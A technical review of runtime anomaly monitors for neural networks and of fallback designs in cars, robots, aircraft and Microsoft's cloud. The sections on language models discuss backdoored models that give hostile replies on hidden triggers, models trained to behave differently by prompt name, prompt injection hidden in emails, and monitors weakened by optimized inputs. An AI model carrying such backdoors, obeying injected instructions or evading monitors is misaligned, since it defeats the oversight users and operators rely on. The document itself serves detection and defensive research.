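*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested perplexity on a model that summarizes BBC news and another that translates English into French. Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail tended to get lower perplexity than BBC articles, so by this measure they looked more familiar. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Stock sentences like this are easy to predict, which may explain some of the low scores.

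Their alternative uses the model's features. They averaged the features of the input tokens into one list, z, and those of the output tokens into another, w. They fitted one Gaussian to the inputs and a second to human-written outputs, using 10,000 examples for summaries and 100,000 for translations. Then they fitted background Gaussians to general web text and to what the model wrote when it received that text. The input score is

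(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀),

where μ and Σ describe the familiar inputs and μ₀ and Σ₀ the background. The output score has the same form. Apart from constants, each is the logarithm of a density ratio.

The table gives the AUROC for separating BBC articles from other texts. The classifier in the last row learned to distinguish the familiar inputs from the background.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
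|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input distance minus background | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output distance minus background | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

In translation, the input score with background reached 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of nine test sets and 0.389 on the ninth, legal text. Perplexity stayed below 0.66 on all nine. Legal text shares much of its vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated it well, so accepting it was correct for a monitor meant to catch errors.

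The density was much worse at ranking summaries by quality within the familiar source, BBC articles. Ren and colleagues measured how closely each score's ranking matched human ratings, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On BBC articles alone, the output score reached 0.053 and perplexity 0.256. With three other sources mixed in, the output score rose to 0.385 and perplexity to 0.300, while adding their percentile ranks gave 0.415. The density identified sources that the model summarizes badly, but it barely separated good BBC summaries from bad ones. The two Gaussians are also separate, so a well-written summary of the wrong article could pass both.

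Subtracting a background works because BBC news is a small part of the web. If ordinary use is as broad as the background, the two Gaussians nearly coincide and every input scores close to zero.

### Normal answers for abnormal reasons

With a trusted sample, a monitor can also check whether a model reached a familiar kind of answer in an unfamiliar way. Paul Christiano proposed this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes his joint work with Mark Xu.

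In ARC's example, a model predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. In all the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swapped it for a fake between two video frames, a good model would correctly predict that the cameras still show a diamond, but the cause of that prediction would be different. ARC wants to find an explanation of how the model's weights produce the prediction on trusted data, then check whether that explanation holds for a new input.

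This differs from looking for strange inputs, since a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation and that finding explanations might be impossible. A density over internal features is a substitute that is easier to obtain, but it describes only which features usually accompany an answer, not how they produce it.

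### Experiments with Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such substitutes on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it named one like Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, geography, science and the sentiment of texts.

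The trusted sample contained only Alice-like answers to the easiest quarter of the questions and used four names. The test used the hardest quarter and 12 other names of each type. This imitates a case where people can check only the easy answers. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version with two names. A detector could succeed on that version by noticing that the prompt did not say "Alice". Adding names made detection worse on most tasks.

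The table gives the average AUROC across tasks. The local outlier factor compares the density of stored examples around the input with the density around its neighbours. Attributions here estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if part of a layer took a different value, such as its average.

| Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Features, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
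| Features, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Normalizing flow, density | – | 0.581 |
| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis distance on its output | – | 0.737 |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.53 on sentiment and 0.49 on city populations, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on both. On Mistral, the detectors averaged 0.91 on city populations. EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. Detection worked well mainly where the average features for Alice and Bob were far apart.

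One result supports the original idea. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral reached 0.828 when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed, compared with 0.790 when they differed. The score therefore responded to something other than wrong answers, though possibly to the type of character in the prompt rather than the reasoning behind the answer.

Attributions did not consistently improve on features. Johnston and colleagues also concatenated the two, which the SRI team had not tested, and report that simple combinations did not help. The flow's density probably scored poorly because the flow was fitted to the original Llama, before the training on Alice and Bob, so the density measured what was usual for that model in general. The distance on the flow's output used the trusted sample, and on addition problems it averaged 0.994, compared with 0.475 for the density.

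Scores that could also use the unlabelled test data did better, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But they need many cases at once, including anomalous ones, so they do not suit a runtime monitor.

### Hidden triggers

ARC suggested backdoors as a test. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained a small Gemma model to give a hostile reply to certain prompts. When the trigger was a fixed tag, the Mahalanobis distance detected it with an AUROC of 0.943. When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the AUROC fell to 0.554. Such a biography is ordinary text, and the model has to infer the job from it.

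Keenan and colleagues' own method makes many small random changes to a copy of the weights and records how the loss on each input varies, rather than using a density. If the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples, the model probably processes them in the same way. The method reached 0.982 on the biography trigger, but it took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for the feature-based monitors. They suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has flagged.

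In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's features on harmless prompts, then flag inputs on which the two models still differ. The public model thus predicts the suspect model's normal features, much as one of the robot monitors predicted normal movements.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that measures how much the features change from each layer to the next, standardizes each change, and combines the layers' scores in a single Mahalanobis distance. The monitor needs only 200 harmless examples and flags inputs before the model writes anything. On two of the four models, it let through fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks on average.

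The false alarm rate averaged between 12% and 16%, above the target of 10%. One likely reason is that the threshold was only partly independent of the fitting data. Min and colleagues left out one example at a time when they estimated how the layers vary together, but they used all 200 examples to calculate each feature's mean and spread.

Inputs or models that someone has optimized against a monitor of internal features can weaken it.

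### Densities against supervised probes

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison between density monitors and a supervised probe. They fitted the monitors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models, using features from the last token of the model's own response. The unsafe cases were harmful requests, hateful language and deliberate attacks. The supervised probe was a linear classifier also trained on labelled unsafe examples.

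Two of their monitors first convert the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. These monitors divide the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, which replace the missing classes, and score only selected features. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Monitor | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught at 5% false alarms |
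|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Sparse features, the most frequent ones | 0.904 | 47% |
| Sparse features, learned selection | 0.909 | 62% |
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 94% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, the best density-style monitor missed 38% of unsafe cases and the probe missed 6%, although the gap in AUROC looks modest. Chen and colleagues treat the probe as an upper limit because it was trained on labelled unsafe examples and a new kind of attack might not resemble them.

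They also argue that any successful monitor must exploit the small set of sparse features that similar inputs share. The evidence is mixed. A plain Gaussian mixture did about as well without sparse features, and choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. They say the mixture exploits this structure implicitly, which makes the claim hard to test.

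A probe can sometimes detect a failure without being trained on examples of it. In 2024, Anthropic built probes from generic pairs of statements, such as yes and no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. These probes detected backdoored behaviour with AUROCs above 0.99. A similar probe from Johnston and colleagues, trained on common misconceptions and correct statements, averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

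### Choosing the trusted sample

The largest failure in the tests by Chen and colleagues came when they added everyday sentence completions and requests for help, two kinds of harmless text that the trusted sample lacked. For the monitor that uses the most frequent sparse features, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe cases flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones, depending on the model. With the new cases counted as safe, this monitor's AUROC was between 0.265 and 0.750.

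Chen and colleagues fixed this by using labels for 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones. The two groups were concentrated in different clusters, so the researchers rescaled the score separately in each cluster. The AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on every model, and the monitor flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless cases. With learned selection, the rescaled monitor slightly outperformed the supervised probe on all six models. But the labelled cases came from the same sources as the test cases, and an engineer would probably have to repeat the labelling and rescaling when users brought up another new topic.

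*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) instead fitted the density to harmful prompts and found that new harmful prompts looked more unusual under the fitted Gaussian than ordinary prompts did. Harmful prompts are so varied that they have no common centre. Reversing the score gave AUROCs of about 0.95, but this version needs harmful examples for fitting.

A broader trusted sample reduces false alarms on new topics but is harder to check. Keenan and colleagues point out that the answers in the sample must be correct and that the engineer must also trust the processes that produced them. In a test on an image classifier, they replaced 5% of the trusted examples with images containing the trigger they wanted to detect, and the AUROC of one version of their method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger had no effect.

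When a model has one specific job, engineers can fit the monitor to examples from that job. Min and colleagues did this to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model has to process. They fitted their monitor to 80 ordinary examples from an email assistant, and separately to 80 from a system that answers questions about code. In both settings, it caught every hidden instruction written as ordinary text. It detected malicious code just as reliably in emails, but among questions about code, where code is normal, detection ranged from 43% on Llama to 100% on the largest model.

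## From flag to fallback: control trials, systems in service and certification

How well a monitor protects users depends on what the system does after a flag. Detecting a hidden instruction in an email, for example, protects the user only if the assistant then refuses to follow it. A needless or badly timed response can also cause harm.

### What a system can do after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the network's answer. This suits software that can safely do nothing, such as a program that sorts X-rays and can leave a doubtful one to a radiologist. Software driving a car at speed doesn't have this option, because doing nothing means carrying straight on, which may be unsafe.

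The system can also refer the decision to a person, if that person has time to take in the situation. The distracted operator in the Uber crash did not have that time. A second sensor responds faster than a person, but it helps only if it fails under different conditions from the first. Fog that blinds one camera will usually blind another, while radar still works.

Control engineers often use a design called Simplex. A complex controller that performs well but has no safety proof runs the system most of the time. Switching logic hands control to a simpler backup, which engineers can verify, while the backup can still bring the system to safety. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so the logic must switch before the car is within 40 metres of an obstacle, with some allowance for the delay before the brakes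 act.

The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex, which transfers control to the backup when a safety condition requires it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes another design, in which the switching logic computes which states the system could soon reach and hands over control if any is unsafe.

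These rules depend on physical quantities such as speed and distance. If a camera network misses an obstacle, a distance rule won't trigger the switch to the fallback. A density monitor can help because its flag doesn't depend on the network's output being correct.

Stopping is the usual last resort, but it isn't always safe. A car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind. In the driving system *AutoAgent0* (2026), a recovery plan has to pass a check before the car follows it. If no plan passes, the car brakes, but braking doesn't carry the same assurance as a checked plan.

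*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a sequence of four fallbacks. The robot first makes a safe stop, then reverses to the last position where it had an acceptable action, then searches more candidates for a new plan, and finally asks a human to take over by remote control. The design assumes that the safe stop is always available, so the other three are presumably meant to get the robot moving again.

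A single flag is usually weak evidence, so the first response can also be milder. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes narrowing the allowed actions when a signal first crosses its threshold, switching to a conservative policy if the breaches persist, and requiring human authorization if the risk stays high. A car, for example, could slow down after one flag and pull over only after many.

### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

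A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour. If the network fails on 1 frame in 10,000 and the monitor catches 95% of these failures, it flags 3.4 of the 3.6 failures an hour, so about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

The table shows results for other false alarm rates, assuming the monitor still catches 95% of faults. In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more faults.

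| False alarm rate | False alarms an hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 360 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 49% |

Whether 0.9% is acceptable depends on the fallback. At that rate there are about 105 false alarms for every real one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if responding to a real one prevents more than about 105 times the harm that responding to a false one causes. Easing off the accelerator might meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway probably would not.

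The length of the fallback also matters. False alarms at this rate come every ten seconds on average. If they came at random and each one started a ten-second fallback, the car would spend half its time in the fallback.

The calculation treats each frame as a separate event, but real faults usually span several frames. One failure in 10,000 frames could mean a single episode of 36 faulty frames, or 3.6 seconds, every ten hours. The monitor then has 36 chances to detect the episode and can wait for evidence from more than one frame.

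### Accumulating evidence over several frames

Neighbouring frames are much alike, so a system that responds only after five flagged frames in a row can still respond to many false alarms. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 32 years of continuous driving. Suppose instead that after one false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of causing another. The 360 false alarms an hour then form about 36 episodes, of which about 24 last at least five frames, so the five-frame rule would remove only a third of the episodes.

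A count of flags also doesn't measure how strange each frame was. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) describes a method that does. It first converts each novelty score to a p-value, the share of calibration examples that score at least as high. If 10 of 1,000 calibration examples do, the p-value is 0.01. For ordinary cases, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

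The method then multiplies together a factor for each p-value,

ε p^(ε − 1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. The factor averages exactly 1 over ordinary cases, like the return on a fair bet. Statisticians call the running product a martingale. It grows large only when small p-values keep turning up, and if ordinary p-values are independent, the chance that it ever exceeds 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Starting from 1, five frames with a p-value of 0.01 bring it to 3,125, so the alarm comes within half a second.

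Cai and Koutsoukos average the product over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so they don't have to choose one. Their p-value formula gives zero when a new score exceeds every calibration score, which makes the product infinite. Adding 1 to both the count and the total fixes this.

A product that runs for a long time becomes slow to react. With ε = 0.5, it typically shrinks by about 18% per ordinary frame. After an hour of ordinary driving, a fault that gives p-values of 0.01 would take more than seven minutes to raise the product to 1,000. The average over ε shrinks much less, but would still take roughly 25 seconds to reach 1,000.

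Cai and Koutsoukos therefore limit the history in two ways. One design multiplies only the factors from a sliding window of recent frames. The other computes a martingale value Mₜ from several reconstructions of the current frame and passes it to a procedure called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ − d).

The allowance d pulls the sum back towards zero during ordinary operation. With an allowance of 2 and an alarm threshold of 12, ordinary frames with M = 1 keep the sum at zero. A single strange frame with M = 8 raises it to 6, and six ordinary frames bring it back to zero. If three strange frames occur in a row, the sum rises to 6, 12 and then 18, and the alarm sounds on the third frame, when the sum first exceeds 12.

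This protection against stray frames can fail because M has no upper limit. Ten reconstructions of one frame, each with a p-value of 0.01, give a product of nearly ten million at ε = 0.5, so a single frame could set off the alarm. Summing the logarithm of M would reduce the problem.

The p-values are not independent in either design, since they come from the same frame or neighbouring ones. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this and recommend choosing the window length based on how strongly successive scores are correlated. Because of this dependence, the 1-in-1,000 guarantee no longer applies, and engineers have to measure the false alarm rate on whole recorded drives.

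In simulated emergency braking, where rain made a camera network misjudge the distance to an obstacle, the method detected the change in under a second with very few false alarms. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in a second. The detectors use only the network's inputs, but a simple variant adds attribution by weighting each pixel by its influence on the network's output. The monitor can then ignore a strange patch of sky that has no effect on steering.

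### Planning so that a fallback stays possible

A correct and timely flag doesn't help if the system is already somewhere the fallback can't work. For example, a delivery drone that loses its vision over a busy road can't land safely. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by changing how the system behaves before the monitor raises a flag.

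In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. The Stanford team assumes that a neural network estimates part of the system's state, such as its position, and that a few other measurements stay accurate even when the network fails. A drone, for instance, still has sensors for its speed and tilt. The engineer also specifies how large an error in the network's estimate the controller can tolerate, and any larger error counts as a fault.

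The engineer then defines a recovery set of states where the system can remain safe indefinitely without the network. For the drone, these might be all positions where it has landed on open ground. At every step, the controller computes two plans. The normal plan carries out the task using the network's estimate. The fallback plan uses only the reliable measurements and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite any expected disturbance and any tolerable error.

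Both plans have to begin with the same action. After that action, the system is still on the path of the fallback plan, so if the monitor flags a fault at the next step, the controller can follow the rest of that plan without having to plan from a faulty estimate. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system always stays within its safety limits if a fallback plan exists at the start and the monitor flags the first fault no later than the step on which it occurs.

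Raising the tolerated error forces the controller to keep wider safety margins in normal operation, while lowering it makes the controller switch to the fallback more often.

### Drones over a road and aircraft on a runway

The team first tested the planner on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor, so these tests measure only the planner's contribution. In one test, the drone's vision failed during landing. A conventional controller that relied on its position estimate crashed, while the new controller broke off the landing and flew away.

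In the other, the drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. The new controller kept a landing site within reach on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller looked for a fallback only after the fault, and had to land on the road.

A more realistic test used the flight simulator X-Plane 11. As an aircraft taxied along a runway, a network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the test included night, rain and snow. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees were tolerable. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

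The monitor's score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to restore it. This error measures novelty but is not a density. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The rate of missed faults stayed within the theoretical limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when the limit was as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, the team saw no aircraft leave the permitted area. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

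In the remaining runs, the stop was unnecessary in hindsight. Some may have contained a real perception fault that would have done no harm, which the team's definition of a false alarm does not count. An unnecessary stop on a runway is still a serious disruption for an airline. The method also cannot return to normal operation after a fallback.

### A bound on missed faults

Conformal thresholds normally limit false alarms and require only fault-free data. Sinha and colleagues use the same idea to limit misses, so they calibrate on faults. For each calibration run in which the network's error exceeded the tolerance, they record the score at the first faulty step. If there are 99 such runs and the engineer accepts a 10% risk of missing a fault, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score reaches the tenth-lowest of the 99. The score of a new fault of the same kind is equally likely to take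 any rank among the resulting 100, so it has a 10% chance of falling below this threshold.

The general bound on the chance of missing a fault, given that one occurs, is

δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV,

where δ is the accepted risk and n is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the circumstances of faults differ between calibration and service. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event.

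The middle term sets a minimum amount of data, by the same arithmetic as for false alarms. Keeping the total below 1% requires more than 99 fault runs. If one run in 50 contains a fault, collecting 100 fault runs takes about 5,000 runs. A density monitor can be trained without failure data, but this guarantee requires recorded failures.

The last term is harder to control. Suppose 20% of faults in service come from a scratched lens and no calibration run included one. TV is then at least 0.2, and the bound exceeds 20% however many runs the engineer collected. Sinha and colleagues made the term zero in their test by using the same mix of weather throughout and collecting the calibration runs with a supervisor. The supervisor knew the aircraft's true position and stopped the aircraft at the first fault. Outside a simulator, nobody can fix the weather, and engineers generally cannot estimate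 the term closely.

The bound holds for any score, so an engineer could replace the autoencoder with a density over inputs, features and outputs and keep the guarantee. A better score would reduce false alarms at the same miss rate. For example, if the tenth-lowest fault score lay above nearly all ordinary scores, false alarms would be rare.

The guarantee is harder to combine with CUSUM. The proof counts an alarm as a miss if it comes even one step after the first fault. A monitor that waits for five frames of evidence lets the controller act on five estimates that may be badly wrong, and the fallback plan does not account for them. Extending the plan to withstand those five steps would require larger safety margins in normal operation.

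### Closed-loop trials in 2025 and 2026

In a closed-loop trial, the flag can change what the system does, so the trial measures the monitor and the fallback together. Recent trials cover a wide range of machines, but most of their monitors predict failure or measure uncertainty rather than model a density.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) tested a simulated walking robot under pushes of different lengths. Its monitor learned to predict whether the robot could still recover, and switched to a balancing policy when recovery became doubtful. The robot fell less often at every level of disturbance, and the improvement was largest for a deliberately weakened walking policy. The result reflects both the monitor's accuracy and the balancing policy's strength.

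Under the hardest pushes, the time between a confident warning and the robot's torso hitting the ground averaged 0.58 seconds. That might be long enough to soften the fall, but a monitor running at ten frames a second would read only five or six frames in that time. An older training method produced a monitor that triggered in more than 86% of harmless states, so the robot could hardly have done any work.

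A trial on a simulated power grid shows why the benefit of a fallback must be reported together with how often it is used. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a controller trained by trial and error ran the network and handed over to a conventional optimizer when its uncertainty was high. Unfamiliar conditions made the learned controller break the grid's operating limits more often, and the researchers compared the resulting cost with the optimizer's.

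| Accepted miss rate | Episodes with fallback | Share of the critical cost gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Handing three quarters of the episodes to the optimizer removed 94% of the gap. Handing over the same number at random would have removed about 76% on average, so the monitor's choice of episodes accounts for about 18 percentage points. At the looser setting, it accounts for about 27 points. An operator who needs the optimizer this often might do better to run it all the time, unless it takes too long to compute.

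Language models offer another way to choose a fallback. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes two such systems for robots. AESOP compares the current situation with past experience, then has a language model select the best fallback. FORTRESS generates new fallback plans while the robot is running, and treats a plan as safe if it avoids known kinds of failure. FORTRESS can therefore use fallbacks that engineers didn't prepare in advance, but a plan that avoids known failures may still lead to an unknown one.

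A gentler approach is to intervene before the monitor raises a flag. *Towards Safe World Models* mentions filters that adjust a controller's actions when the robot approaches states with little support in the training data. A density model could measure that support. The robot would then slow down or turn back as conditions became less familiar, without suddenly switching controllers.

Many monitors have not yet been used to trigger a fallback. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked recorded robot runs by a score computed from a policy's internal features, but tested no fallback. It warns that repeating an action, sending a dummy command or aborting does not recover the task. It argues that a proper trial must set the alarm threshold on separate clean data and measure false alarms, misses and the time left to respond.

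*Towards Safe World Models* recommends that reports also include failed handovers, how often the fallback was unavailable, and how much useful work the system lost through caution. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* calls for reporting how often the fallback is used alongside the collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly can avoid collisions without doing anything useful.

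The small number of trials also limits what they can show. *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses a monitor's predictions to start recovery behaviours in sorting and packing tasks, with 40 trials in simulation and 40 on a real two-armed robot. Even 40 runs without a missed failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that misses occur in fewer than about 7% of runs.

### Deoxys, a fallback in daily service

Microsoft's cloud has a fallback trigger in service. When a server stops responding, the system can either reboot it or move its virtual machines (the simulated computers that customers rent) to another server, and the wrong choice prolongs the outage. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that makes this decision.

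In service, Deoxys chooses between the actions with a causal forest rather than a neural network. The forest is a large set of decision trees that estimates how much longer the machines would be down under one action than under the other, with a confidence interval for the difference. If the estimated difference is less than 1 unit of time and the interval is wider than 15 units, Deoxys falls back to the hand-written rules that Microsoft used before. Microsoft does not disclose the length of the unit. About 2.3% of requests trigger this fallback.

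Microsoft compared Deoxys with the old rules from February 25 to June 25, 2023, in 23 regions containing about a third of its servers. It randomly assigned each server to one policy or the other. The old rules handled 845 events and Deoxys handled 802. With Deoxys, average downtime was 53% lower and the interruption rate was 49.5% lower.

These figures describe the whole system. In a separate experiment on the fallback alone, the fallback made interruptions 18.1% less frequent but left downtime similar. That effect is surprisingly large, since the fallback applies to only about one request in 43. Those requests would have to account for at least 18% of all interruptions, perhaps because a wrong choice leads to repeated failures on the same server. Some of the difference may be chance.

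The trigger is the model's uncertainty, not the density of its inputs, and an unusual input does not always raise that uncertainty. Decision trees treat all values beyond their last split point the same. If a server ran ten times as many virtual machines as any in the training data, the forest would give it the same estimate and interval as the largest server in that data. A density model of the diagnostic signals would flag this case. Zhang and colleagues trained the first version of Deoxys on 20,218 past events, which could also be used to fit the density model. However, they describe the number of signals as large, which makes the density harder to estimate.

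The rule also misses some uncertain decisions. If the estimated difference is 5 units and the interval runs from −15 to 25, either action could be better, but Deoxys follows the model's recommendation because 5 is not close enough to zero.

Deoxys also has a simpler safeguard that intervenes more often. It counts how many times each server has failed in the past ten days. If the count exceeds ten, Deoxys moves the virtual machines and asks a person to investigate. About 8% of requests meet this condition, and in 13% of those the model had recommended a reboot. A later analysis found that more than 96% of the servers in these overruled cases were prone to errors that a reboot could not correct. Counting repeated failures is a basic way to accumulate evidence over time, and it needs no model of uncertainty or density.

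Fallback is easier in a data centre than on a road. The old rules are always available and had been used for years, and an unnecessary fallback causes at most some extra downtime. Microsoft could also compare policies by assigning them to servers at random, which few regulators would allow with aircraft.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed the public consultation in March 2026. As of September, it had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

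EASA's first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. According to the notice reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it applies to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. EASA's latest concept paper, released in draft, extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

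For a monitor, the most relevant part of EASA's guidance is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the AI component is supposed to work. Dario and colleagues quote the agency's definition, which includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. They add that safety authorities recommend collecting training data that represent this domain, and that EASA stresses the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A density monitor fits this approach if the data used to fit it cover the whole domain.

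In a paper for an aviation conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists data governance, human oversight and monitoring in operation among the practical matters for national authorities. These broad headings do not specify which score a monitor should use or how many faults it may miss.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing more detailed guidance, ARP6983/ED-324. A draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot, and in 2025 the bodies hoped to publish it in June 2026 (slides, SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 lists it among the standards under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

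The draft limits the first edition to supervised learning and to models that do not change after deployment. It also excludes functions that need an assurance level above C on aviation's scale, which runs from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. The slides contain no specific requirements for runtime monitors. Fitting a density without labels is unsupervised learning, so the first edition may not cover the monitor even where it covers the network being monitored. It would also exclude monitors that keep learning in service, like the updated robot monitors.

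The draft derives requirements for performance and data quality from the needs of the whole system. The acceptable miss rate for a runway monitor would then depend on what a missed error could do to the aircraft and on what other protection the aircraft has, so a high AUROC on a benchmark would not be enough to show that the monitor's miss rate is acceptable.

### Road vehicles

Car makers work with several overlapping standards. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains how two of them cover different hazards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities or specification are inadequate, such as when a neural network that processes camera images runs exactly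 as built but misses a pedestrian. A density monitor is most useful for this second kind of hazard.

In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues criticized the existing standards for offering only high-level principles and leaving the concrete methods open to interpretation. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, builds on the two older standards and covers both development datasets and safety measures during operation. A car maker that relies on a density monitor would therefore have to justify the data used to fit and calibrate the monitor, as well as the network's training data, and show that the car can still reach a safe state when the monitor raises a flag.
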